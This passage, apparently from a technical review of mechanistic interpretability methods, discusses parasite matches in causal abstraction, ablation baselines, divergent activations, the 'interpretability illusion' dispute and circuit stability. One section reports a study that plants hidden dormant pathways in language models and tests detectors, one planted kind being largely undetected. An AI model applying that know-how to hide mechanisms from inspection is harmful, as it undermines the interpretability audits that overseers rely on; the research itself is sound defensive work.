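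Rotations are less likely to produce a false match, but they still can. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a difference. In the example with two numbers, the best rotation would raise the verb's number by 1, exactly to the threshold. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and +3 instead, a rotation could also turn "is" into "are".

### Gender and verbs, carrying and addition

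Real models contain directions that can be joined in this way. Sutter and colleagues searched Pythia-1B for a variable through which the subject's gender controls the verb's number. They used maps that rotate the activation and then apply a linear transformation to two of its coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than rotations. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the maps had strong effects on new sentences at many layers, and these effects were larger than those of rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps with the best map shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both shifted the odds about 12-fold, so rotations may be finding parasites there too.

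The agreement result is harmless in itself, because nobody believes that English verbs agree with the subject's gender, and a competent model already rules the algorithm out by following "the woman" with "is". Such a match is more dangerous when the algorithm is plausible and gives the right answers. For example, a model adding two-digit numbers might store whether the units digits add up to more than 9 and, if they do, carry a one to the tens. An earlier benchmark proposed this algorithm, but rotations did not find the variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets more than 99% of such sums right.

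The more flexible maps did find a matching carry mechanism. In one example, the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not. A successful swap changes the model's answer from 91 to 81. A researcher could easily have stopped here and reported that the model carries the one. Sutter and colleagues ran three further checks.

They moved activations to many points in the plane that the map picked out and recorded the output at each. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For addition, the sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but all of them lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving the activations along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. The direction that distinguishes the sums is therefore perpendicular to the one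 that changes the answer, as in the gender neuron example.

The researchers then deleted the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the model relied on this plane to carry the one, we would expect a much larger drop. As the researchers acknowledge, the test is not conclusive because other components can compensate for a deletion.

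The most persuasive check was to search for variables that the model has no reason to have, by training maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9 instead of by 10. Every search succeeded, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. A correct method of addition has no use for a variable that adds 7 whenever the units digits sum to more than 9. Since the search found a carry of 7 just as readily, its success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model carries the one.

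These checks discredit the variable that the search found, but they do not show that the model has no carry variable. The model might store one in a nonlinear form, which would explain why rotations missed it.

### Several explanations for one network

The search can also find several mechanisms that pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied small networks trained on simple logical functions, for which they could list every candidate explanation. They found that many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour and that a single circuit often had several interpretations. According to a summary by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, they also found that several algorithms could align with the same network and that one algorithm could align with different parts of it.

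One reason for this is redundancy, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Another is that different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true" can be computed as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Interventions on the intermediate steps can sometimes distinguish such algorithms, but several remained possible in Méloux and colleagues' networks.

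Feature dictionaries have a similar problem. The researcher chooses how many features a sparse autoencoder has, and Leask and colleagues (2025) found that this choice affects what the features are. Some features in larger dictionaries captured information that smaller dictionaries lacked. Features from a large dictionary could also often be broken down. For example, a feature for Einstein decomposed into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

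Ablating "the Einstein feature" is therefore another treatment with several versions. One dictionary may have a single Einstein feature to ablate, while in another the same edit requires changing several features that are also active on texts about other people. The two ablations remove different things, so a causal claim about a feature should name the dictionary that the feature came from.

### Making a match harder to achieve

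One reply to the any-algorithm theorem is to fix the class of maps before looking at the results. The experiments with known mechanisms support restricting the class, because linear maps could tell the two formulas apart and nonlinear maps could not. A researcher who tries rotations, then linear maps, then a neural network, and reports the first success has effectively used the most flexible class. But the restriction is an assumption about how the model stores information, and the conclusion holds only if that assumption does. The addition experiment also shows that a little extra flexibility can be enough to create a parasite.

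Comparing the trained model with a random one tests how much of the match the map can produce by itself. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, rotations could not match the equality algorithm to small random networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. If a map scores 100% on a random model, the same score on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the mechanism.

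However, a random model is a poor control for parasite features. A parasite in the addition task depends on a direction that changes numerical answers in a regular way, and the model probably acquired that direction in training. A better control keeps the trained model and replaces the algorithm with an absurd one, as in the search for a carry of 7. Hewitt and Liang's control, which assigns random tags to words, is similar, and researchers have adapted it to causal abstraction.

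The map should also work on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main experiment on the names task, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the match with the random 410-million-parameter model disappeared, probably because the map had memorised particular names. In the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100% and the linear map stayed reasonably accurate.

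This test also misses some cases. The hierarchical equality networks were tested on new random objects, and maps on random networks still scored over 80%. Parasite features can also generalise, because the two directions they join are real and work on new inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues made the topic of a sentence control its sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, with entertainment standing for "positive" and food for "negative". Training sentences used words such as "movie" and "dinner", while test sentences used new adjectives and new topic words such as "concert" and "breakfast". Swapping the topic still made the target label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

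Another reply is that more than one explanation can be correct. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat an algorithm as a deliberate simplification, made by leaving out variables, merging variables, and merging values. Two algorithms that differ only in how much they leave out can therefore both be faithful to the same network. For example, one algorithm for hierarchical equality stores both equality checks, and another stores only the left one. In networks with 32 neurons per layer, DAS matched each of them with up to 99% accuracy.

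The two formulas for "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)" are not related in this way, because neither formula's pair of stored variables can be computed from the other's. Reporting them as equivalent would hide that the researchers had trained the network to store only one pair. A researcher with several well-matched algorithms can still look for what they share. If every algorithm that passes the controls stores the left equality check in the first layer, that finding does not depend on which algorithm she prefers.

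## Interventions that push a model outside its normal states

A single fixed intervention can mislead, as can a search for a mechanism that has too much freedom. Researchers patch, ablate and steer models mostly to learn how they work on ordinary text. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that drawing such conclusions from an intervention assumes the altered state is realistic for the model, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. In some of the experiments they discuss, researchers multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

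### What to put in an activation's place

Researchers who ablate a component have to replace its output with something. They have used zeros, the component's average output, random noise, its output on another prompt and, more recently, a constant found by optimisation.

Replacing a component's output with zero, its average, or its value from another prompt is not neutral for every component. Suppose an attention head outputs 9 for half of the prompts and 11 for the other half. Setting the output to zero removes the difference between the two kinds of prompt, but also removes a constant 10 that the later layers have always received. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant, although the head never outputs 10. A value from another prompt is one the head does produce, but it may not fit the rest of the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled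 than zero and generally recommend values from another prompt, which tend to keep the model closer to its normal states.

The method used to corrupt a prompt can change which part of a model seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring its clean activations. One adds strong random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, as in the original causal tracing experiments. The other swaps the tokens for similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower" becomes "The Colosseum". They tested both on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits the theory that the model recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers, but with swapped tokens the peak hardly stood out. When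 they varied how many layers they restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens.

In the names task, adding noise and swapping names picked out different heads. With noise, a head that normally helps to detect the repeated name even appeared to harm performance. On ordinary prompts, the Name Mover heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. When the second "John" became "Mary", they behaved as usual with the two names' roles reversed. When noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered only 49% of the lost logit difference after noise, compared with 104% after the swap. The noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information about which name was repeated, which may explain why the two methods picked out different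 heads. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion means that later layers lose information about the prompt. Spoofing means that the replacement value gives them false information, so that they treat the prompt as a different one or react in a way they never did in training. In their view, a component's importance should reflect deletion alone. They therefore replace its output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals:

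$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X, a),\, M(X))\big].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction on prompt $X$, $M(X, a)$ is its prediction when the component outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two differ. Replacing the component's output with a constant removes all of its information about the particular prompt. Using zero, the average or a value from a randomly chosen prompt also removes all of that information, but can never do less damage on average than using $a^*$, so any additional damage must be spoofing.

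Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the names task.

| Replacement value | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of the damage from this value (median component) | Rank correlation with the last row |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt of the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
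| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from the same sentence with other names | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, so most of what it measured was spoofing. Replacing a component's value with its value from the same sentence with other names did only slightly more damage than using the constant, and these two methods ranked the components similarly. The constant is more practical because it doesn't require writing a matching sentence for every prompt.

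The optimal constant doesn't guarantee a natural state, because the formula doesn't require $a^*$ to be a value that the component ever outputs. It could even be the value that best activates the backup heads. A small loss would then show that the model can perform well without the component, which is how Li and Janson define unimportance, but the component might still contribute a lot to the output in an ordinary run.

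### How two natural states combine into an unnatural one

Even when both prompts are ordinary, patching can produce an unnatural state, because it replaces only part of an activation. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circle. Suppose that the natural activations for one class of inputs are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius $r$. One of them lies at the right edge of the disc, $(r, 0)$, and another at the top, $(0, r)$, measured from the centre. Taking the first number from the one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

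$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

This point lies about 41% further out than any natural state, although each of its coordinates occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates is always safe only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is itself natural. A natural region without gaps or dents meets this condition only if it is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

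The two-number model of refusal has such a constraint, since its numbers always differ by 1. A long harmful prompt gives (4, 3) and a short harmless one gives (−4, −3). Combining the first number from the harmful prompt with the second from the harmless one gives (4, −3), which differ by 7.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods push a language model's activations from natural ones: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping a subspace found by a version of DAS. They mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set have to move, on average, to match another set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. They stress that this does not make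 the methods invalid or the conclusions drawn from them wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states a divergence, and they distinguish harmless from pernicious cases. A divergence is harmless if later computation ignores it. For example, if $W$ is the next matrix of weights and $v$ is a change with $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.$$

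The state (4, −3) is harmless in this sense. The later layers of the two-number model use only the first number, so the model refuses just as it would for (4, 3).

A pernicious divergence activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Suppose the two-number model also has a neuron that triggers refusal whenever the second number exceeds the first by more than 2, which never happens on ordinary prompts. A researcher takes a short harmful prompt that the model answers, with numbers (−2, −3), and replaces the second number with the one from a long prompt. This gives (−2, 3), so the neuron fires and the model refuses. She would naturally conclude that the model refuses long prompts because of the second number, when in ordinary use it refuses them because of the first.

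Grant and colleagues constructed a small network where this happens with a difference of averages. A state is four numbers $(a, b, c, d)$, which feed three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \max(0,\; b - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \max(0,\; a + b - c - d).$$

The network assigns the input to class A if the units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. The average class A state minus the average class B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

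| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the difference turns both B states into A, so the intervention always succeeds. But in the first case it works through $u_3$, which is zero in all four natural states.

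A divergence can also have no visible effect until the context changes. An extended version of the network has a third class, C, and another number that represents the context. One of the altered states still gives A when that number is low, but gives C when it is between 0.75 and 1, a range where no natural state gives C. A researcher who tested only low values would miss the change.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't affect the layer's output, but it alters the individual products of weights and activations that add up to that output, so it could mislead someone describing those products. A researcher might deliberately add such a change to check that later layers are unaffected by it.

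### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one form of pernicious divergence, which they call an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first number varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. The third varies with the input and determines the output.

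Suppose a researcher patches values from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. Patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also gives 5, because it changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This second patch takes the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs and writes part of it into $h_2$, which no input would change.

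They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name comes first in the Mary and John sentence, once in the activations inside MLP layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The original study of the task did not find that this MLP layer contributes much. The table gives the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

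| What the patch replaced | Inside MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, the disconnected part is the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. In the residual stream, it is the part that cannot affect where the three Name Movers attend. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when this part is removed, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly improves the model's performance. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests.

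Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer receives the information passed between the components, so some direction inside it will distinguish the inputs, and another will affect what the later component reads. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions inside a GPT-2 small MLP layer have no effect on its output, so many directions can be disconnected. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They think it implausible that every such layer takes part in the task.

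Makelov and colleagues' argument may also explain Hase and colleagues' finding that locating a fact does not predict where to edit it. A small weight edit can work through a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits with interventions on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer.

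Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say these directions reveal how networks spread information across neurons. They first argue that the test would classify even $h_3$ in the small network as illusory. Removing the part of $h_3$ that doesn't affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. They don't find this suspicious, because there is no reason to expect the directions in which ordinary activations vary to be orthogonal to those that have no effect through the next weights.

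Their other objections are to the experiments. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly about 92% of the time, and they interpret this as failing to find any relevant structure. The share of the logit difference removed can be large even if the model's behaviour hardly changes. In their example, a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as about 50%. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction can pass this test by always producing the second fact's answer, so passing is not evidence about how the model recalls facts. Finally, Makelov and colleagues support their account by showing that the disconnected part separates the two kinds of sentence better than the rest of the direction does, which is only a correlation.

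The objection about $h_3$ holds, but not quite for the reason given. The 80% loss arises because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and with one the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test fails to separate the two directions however one does the calculation.

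The 4.2% is weaker evidence against the illusion. The model began with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, so removing 46.7% of the logit difference leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that several components often share a signal. Three components with this much influence would reverse the answer. The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, but it doesn't apply to the names task, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

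Both groups conclude that the MLP layer holds hardly any information about the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% inside the MLP layer. Patching the whole layer is better evidence for this conclusion than the disputed test, because it gives the layer an activation that it produces on another prompt. It doesn't rule out that the layer contains two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the same cancellation would have to occur in layer after layer.

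### Planted pathways

In an ordinary model nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the wrong pathway, so neither side could count them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, published in September, got around this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b),$$

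where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is larger than $u \cdot x$ ever gets on the benchmark's prompts. The unit therefore stays at zero on all of those prompts and leaves the model's behaviour on them unchanged, but an intervention can push $u \cdot x$ past $b$. By repeating each intervention with the pathways switched off, the researchers could tell which successes depended on them. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using two tasks: subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

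One way to find the wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far each altered activation lies from the natural ones. Liu and Chen scored such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, where chance is 0.5. Two standard distances, one to the nearest natural activation and one to a flat surface fitted through nearby ones, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. In most settings, the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to the natural states than the genuine ones were, so discarding the most distant activations would have removed mainly genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

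Their own detector examines what happens after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, they recorded the range of values it takes in ordinary runs that give the same output, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeated the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range. The score is the part of the decision that disappears:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(Y)\,(Y - Y_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |Y| \text{ on ordinary prompts}},$$

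where $Y$ is the logit difference. A score of 1 means that clamping removed as much of the logit difference as a typical ordinary prompt has.

This test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for three kinds of planted pathway: new units, extra input to one existing neuron, and extra input spread over 64 neurons. Some of this success is by design, because new units are always at zero in ordinary runs. Clamping therefore nearly switches them off, and the researchers also defined the right answers by switching them off. They call these three kinds a sanity check.

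The fourth kind is harder. It spreads the extra input over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural. Clamping scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that first moves the later activations towards combinations seen in similar ordinary runs scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 on pronouns in GPT-2. Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

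They also trained DAS on models that already contained pathways. The DAS objective does not favour the model's usual mechanism over an easier one. On the pronoun task, with the three easier kinds of pathway, more than half of the decision came through the pathway in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. The share was lower for verb agreement, and in GPT-2 it was only 0.2 to 7%.

### What the clamping test finds in unmodified models

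The experiments with planted pathways show that this can happen but don't measure how often. Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted pathways. For each standard method, including full patches, differences of averages and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1.

They also tried a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction found by ordinary DAS or the directions in which the activations vary most. If the excluded directions contained the real variable, any success would have to come from elsewhere. When the restricted search in Pythia-6.9B excluded only the DAS direction and the single most variable direction, it changed the answer in 24 to 33% of attempts, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The model's real signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

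In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of successes for verb agreement scored above 1, both when Liu and Chen excluded one of the most variable directions (49 of 154) and when they excluded four (47 of 155). For pronouns, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 did. All the scores above 1 came from interventions at the last token, and they were rare relative to the number of attempts, since the restricted search for verb agreement succeeded only about 6% of the time. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates for a wrong mechanism, because later layers may react to the clamping itself and make the score too high.

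The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia could be underestimates, because the test can miss wrong-mechanism successes. In models with planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80 to 94% of these successes for the three easier kinds but at most 2.6% for the fourth. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention. All of the interventions altered the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues advise researchers to work because they expect fewer illusions there. The results therefore don't show how common dormant pathways are when researchers intervene inside MLP layers.

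### Keeping interventions closer to natural states

Working in the residual stream and patching in values from similar prompts are easy ways to avoid some of these problems. When researchers train an alignment map, they can also add a penalty for unnatural states. Grant and colleagues used a penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, training with the penalty alone cut the divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting maps worked better on classes of input they had not been trained on. The researchers caution that hidden pathways may still be active even when divergence is reduced.

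An average of natural states can be unnatural. In the four-number network, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero there, so the network assigns it to class B. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving an altered state to the nearest point between natural ones, which in this network is the same average for both altered states. This correction removes the success that depended on $u_3$, but also the one that worked through $u_1$, which class A inputs do use. Liu and Chen mention a more flexible method by Luo and colleagues, who train a generative model on activations and use it to move steered activations back into the natural region. This method still evaluates a state only at the point of intervention, where distance was a poor guide in the planted models.

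Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the layers after the intervention. They tested this on the pronoun task in GPT-2 with the three easier kinds of pathway. The penalty lowered DAS's success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%, and reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on the planted pathways from nearly all to below 5%. With the penalty, the restricted search succeeded less often, but planted pathways still accounted for 92 to 100% of its successes, presumably because it could not access the model's own mechanism. So the penalty helps only if the search can find the real variable.

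### When an unnatural state does no harm

Whether an intervention pushes a model outside its normal states doesn't matter for a claim that is only about what the intervention will do. If a developer plans to add a steering vector to make a chatbot more polite, they can measure the effect of adding it by running the model with and without the vector. That measurement is valid whether the vector works through the model's usual mechanism for politeness or through a pathway that no prompt has ever activated. Liu and Chen make a similar exception for claims that a subspace is sufficient to control a behaviour.

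The developer still has to test the vector at the strength she will use and in the kinds of conversation she will use it for. An unnatural state may cause no side effects in short conversations but trigger unrelated behaviour in a long one, just as the extended four-number network switched to class C when its context changed.

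## How far a causal finding reaches: one output, an average, new prompts

Even an intervention that keeps a model in ordinary states provides evidence only about the prompts researchers ran it on. A developer investigating a harmful answer wants to know what caused that one answer. A paper about a circuit usually reports an average over many prompts, and readers may apply that average to prompts nobody has tested.

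### Causes hidden by a backup

The simplest definition of causation is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea, called counterfactual dependence, in 1973. Most experiments on model components also use it, because they change a component and check whether the output changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that relying on counterfactual dependence makes researchers miss causes in predictable ways.

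Suppose a model answers "Mary" whenever the total signal for "Mary" is above 1. Head A writes a signal of 2. Head B writes 2 only if A writes nothing, as a backup head might. In a normal run, A writes 2 and B writes nothing. If a researcher removes A, B writes 2 instead, so neither the total nor the answer changes. The answer therefore does not depend on A, although A supplied the whole signal in the normal run. Measuring more precisely would not help, because the effect of removing A is zero.

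Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles this case by letting the researcher hold other parts of the system fixed while she tests the suspected cause. B was inactive in the actual run, so she keeps it inactive and removes A. The total falls to 0 and the answer changes, so A counts as a cause. In a language model, this amounts to patching one head while freezing the later ones.

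If both heads write 2 at once, freezing B at its actual value does not show that A is a cause, because removing A leaves a signal of 2, which is still above the threshold of 1. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition also allows a researcher, within limits, to give B a value it did not have. With B removed, removing A changes the answer, so A counts as a cause, and the same reasoning makes B a cause. Removing either head alone lowers the total from 4 to 2, so a researcher would notice each head's effect by measuring the logit difference but not by counting changed answers.

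Mueller also points out that dependence is generally not transitive. Suppose head S raises the wrong name's score by 1 and also triggers head T, which lowers it by 1. T's output depends on S, and the score depends on T, since removing T alone raises it by 1. But removing S leaves the score unchanged, because both contributions disappear. A circuit diagram built by testing neighbouring parts can therefore show an unbroken path from one part to another even though changing the first has no overall effect on the second.

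### What the model would have written

Chatbots usually pick their tokens at random, so what a model would have written after some change depends partly on what happens to the random draw. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the model originally drew C, these probabilities alone don't determine whether it would still have drawn C after the intervention.

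The answer depends on how the program turns probabilities into a token. In interval sampling, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token and draws a number $u$ from that range. With the tokens in the order A, B, C, the token C occupies 0.8 to 1 both before and after the intervention, so it stays C with certainty. In Gumbel sampling, the program adds independent random noise $g_i$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each log-probability and picks the token with the highest score:

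$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(\log p_i + g_i).$$

This also picks each token with exactly its stated probability. But for C to win both before and after the intervention, it has to beat A at A's higher probability of 0.5 and B at B's higher probability of 0.5. The chance of that is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

C won the original draw with probability 0.2, so the probability that it would have won again is $\frac{1}{6} / 0.2 = \frac{5}{6}$. In the remaining cases the token becomes B, because A's score fell.

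| How the program draws | What a drawn C becomes | Share of all outputs that change |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals in the order A, B, C | C | 20% |
| Intervals in the order A, C, B | B | 40% |
| Gumbel noise | C (5/6) or B (1/6) | 23% |
| A fresh draw | A (0.3), B (0.5) or C (0.2) | 66% |

Listing the tokens in a different order is enough to change the answer from "it would have stayed C" to "it would have become B". All four procedures give the same probabilities before and after the intervention, so we could not tell them apart even with an unlimited number of separate samples from the model.

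In 2024, two groups used Gumbel sampling to generate counterfactual versions of whole texts. Chatzi and colleagues reused the random noise from the first run when they regenerated a text after a change. Ravfogel and colleagues started from an existing text, inferred noise that could have produced it, and applied the same noise to a model after an intervention. Ravfogel's group found that common interventions had considerable side effects on the text. Both methods match the noise by position. Once the two versions diverge, the fortieth draw may be used to choose between different words in a different sentence, so holding it fixed has little meaning.

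Fresh draws make it hard to see the effect of an intervention on single outputs. In the example, a run before the intervention and a run after it give different outputs 66% of the time, but two runs of the unchanged model already differ 62% of the time. Counting changed outputs would therefore show a difference of only four percentage points, although the intervention moved 20 percentage points of probability from A to B. Comparing the probabilities, or how often each token appears over many runs, avoids this problem. For such averages, it doesn't matter which of the four procedures the program uses.

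### Which counterfactuals researchers can check

In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. Their example is the question of what a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have written if its activations at layer 5 had been those for "The Colosseum is in". As with refusal, they argue that patching alone does not give the answer. Inferring the hidden conditions behind the original run requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how everything relevant responds.

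This seems too pessimistic when the change is to an activation and the researcher can run the model. The network's code and weights are a structural causal model of its activations. Once the prompt is fixed, the only hidden condition is the random draw. If the model always picks the most probable token, there is no random draw, and patching answers the question about the Eiffel Tower directly. If the model samples, a developer who has recorded the sampling program and its random numbers can repeat the run with the change. If she knows the program but not the numbers, she can calculate a probability such as 5/6. An outsider who knows neither cannot choose between the rows of the table.

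The claim is much more convincing for changes to concepts. In the earlier example of clinical notes from several hospitals, the model gives a definite output for each rewrite of a patient's note, but rerunning it does not show which rewrite is the right one. Rerunning the model also does not settle what would have happened "if the model had not regarded the request as harmful", since several edits to the activations could count as that change. To answer these questions, a researcher needs outside information, such as pairs of texts known to differ only in the concept.

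### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Most claims about circuits concern averages. For each connection $e$ between two components, let $S(e, x, x')$ be the effect of patching it on prompt $x$ with its value from a corrupted prompt $x'$. The estimand is the mean over a population of such pairs,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}[S(e, x, x')].$$

Researchers estimate this from a sample of prompts and then keep the connections with the largest averages.

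Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Computing exact effects is slow, so many searches use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each activation. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

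An effect that varies a lot between prompts can still have a precise average. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of only 1.6% of the mean. Choosing which connections to keep in a circuit is less reliable. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, each has a standard deviation of half its mean, they vary independently, and the circuit has room for only one. A researcher would pick the stronger connection about 61% of the time with 100 prompts, and almost always with 10,000. A full model has thousands of connections, and many of them may be close to the cut-off.

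Méloux and colleagues tested whole circuits with the bootstrap. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the original with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, including the names task. Two circuits of 100 connections each with that index share about 72. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

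The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Oddly, new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did, although ordinary averages should vary by similar amounts in both cases if the datasets are equally large. The paraphrasing figure also leaves out one of the three tasks. These numbers are therefore weak evidence that circuits persist when prompts are rephrased.

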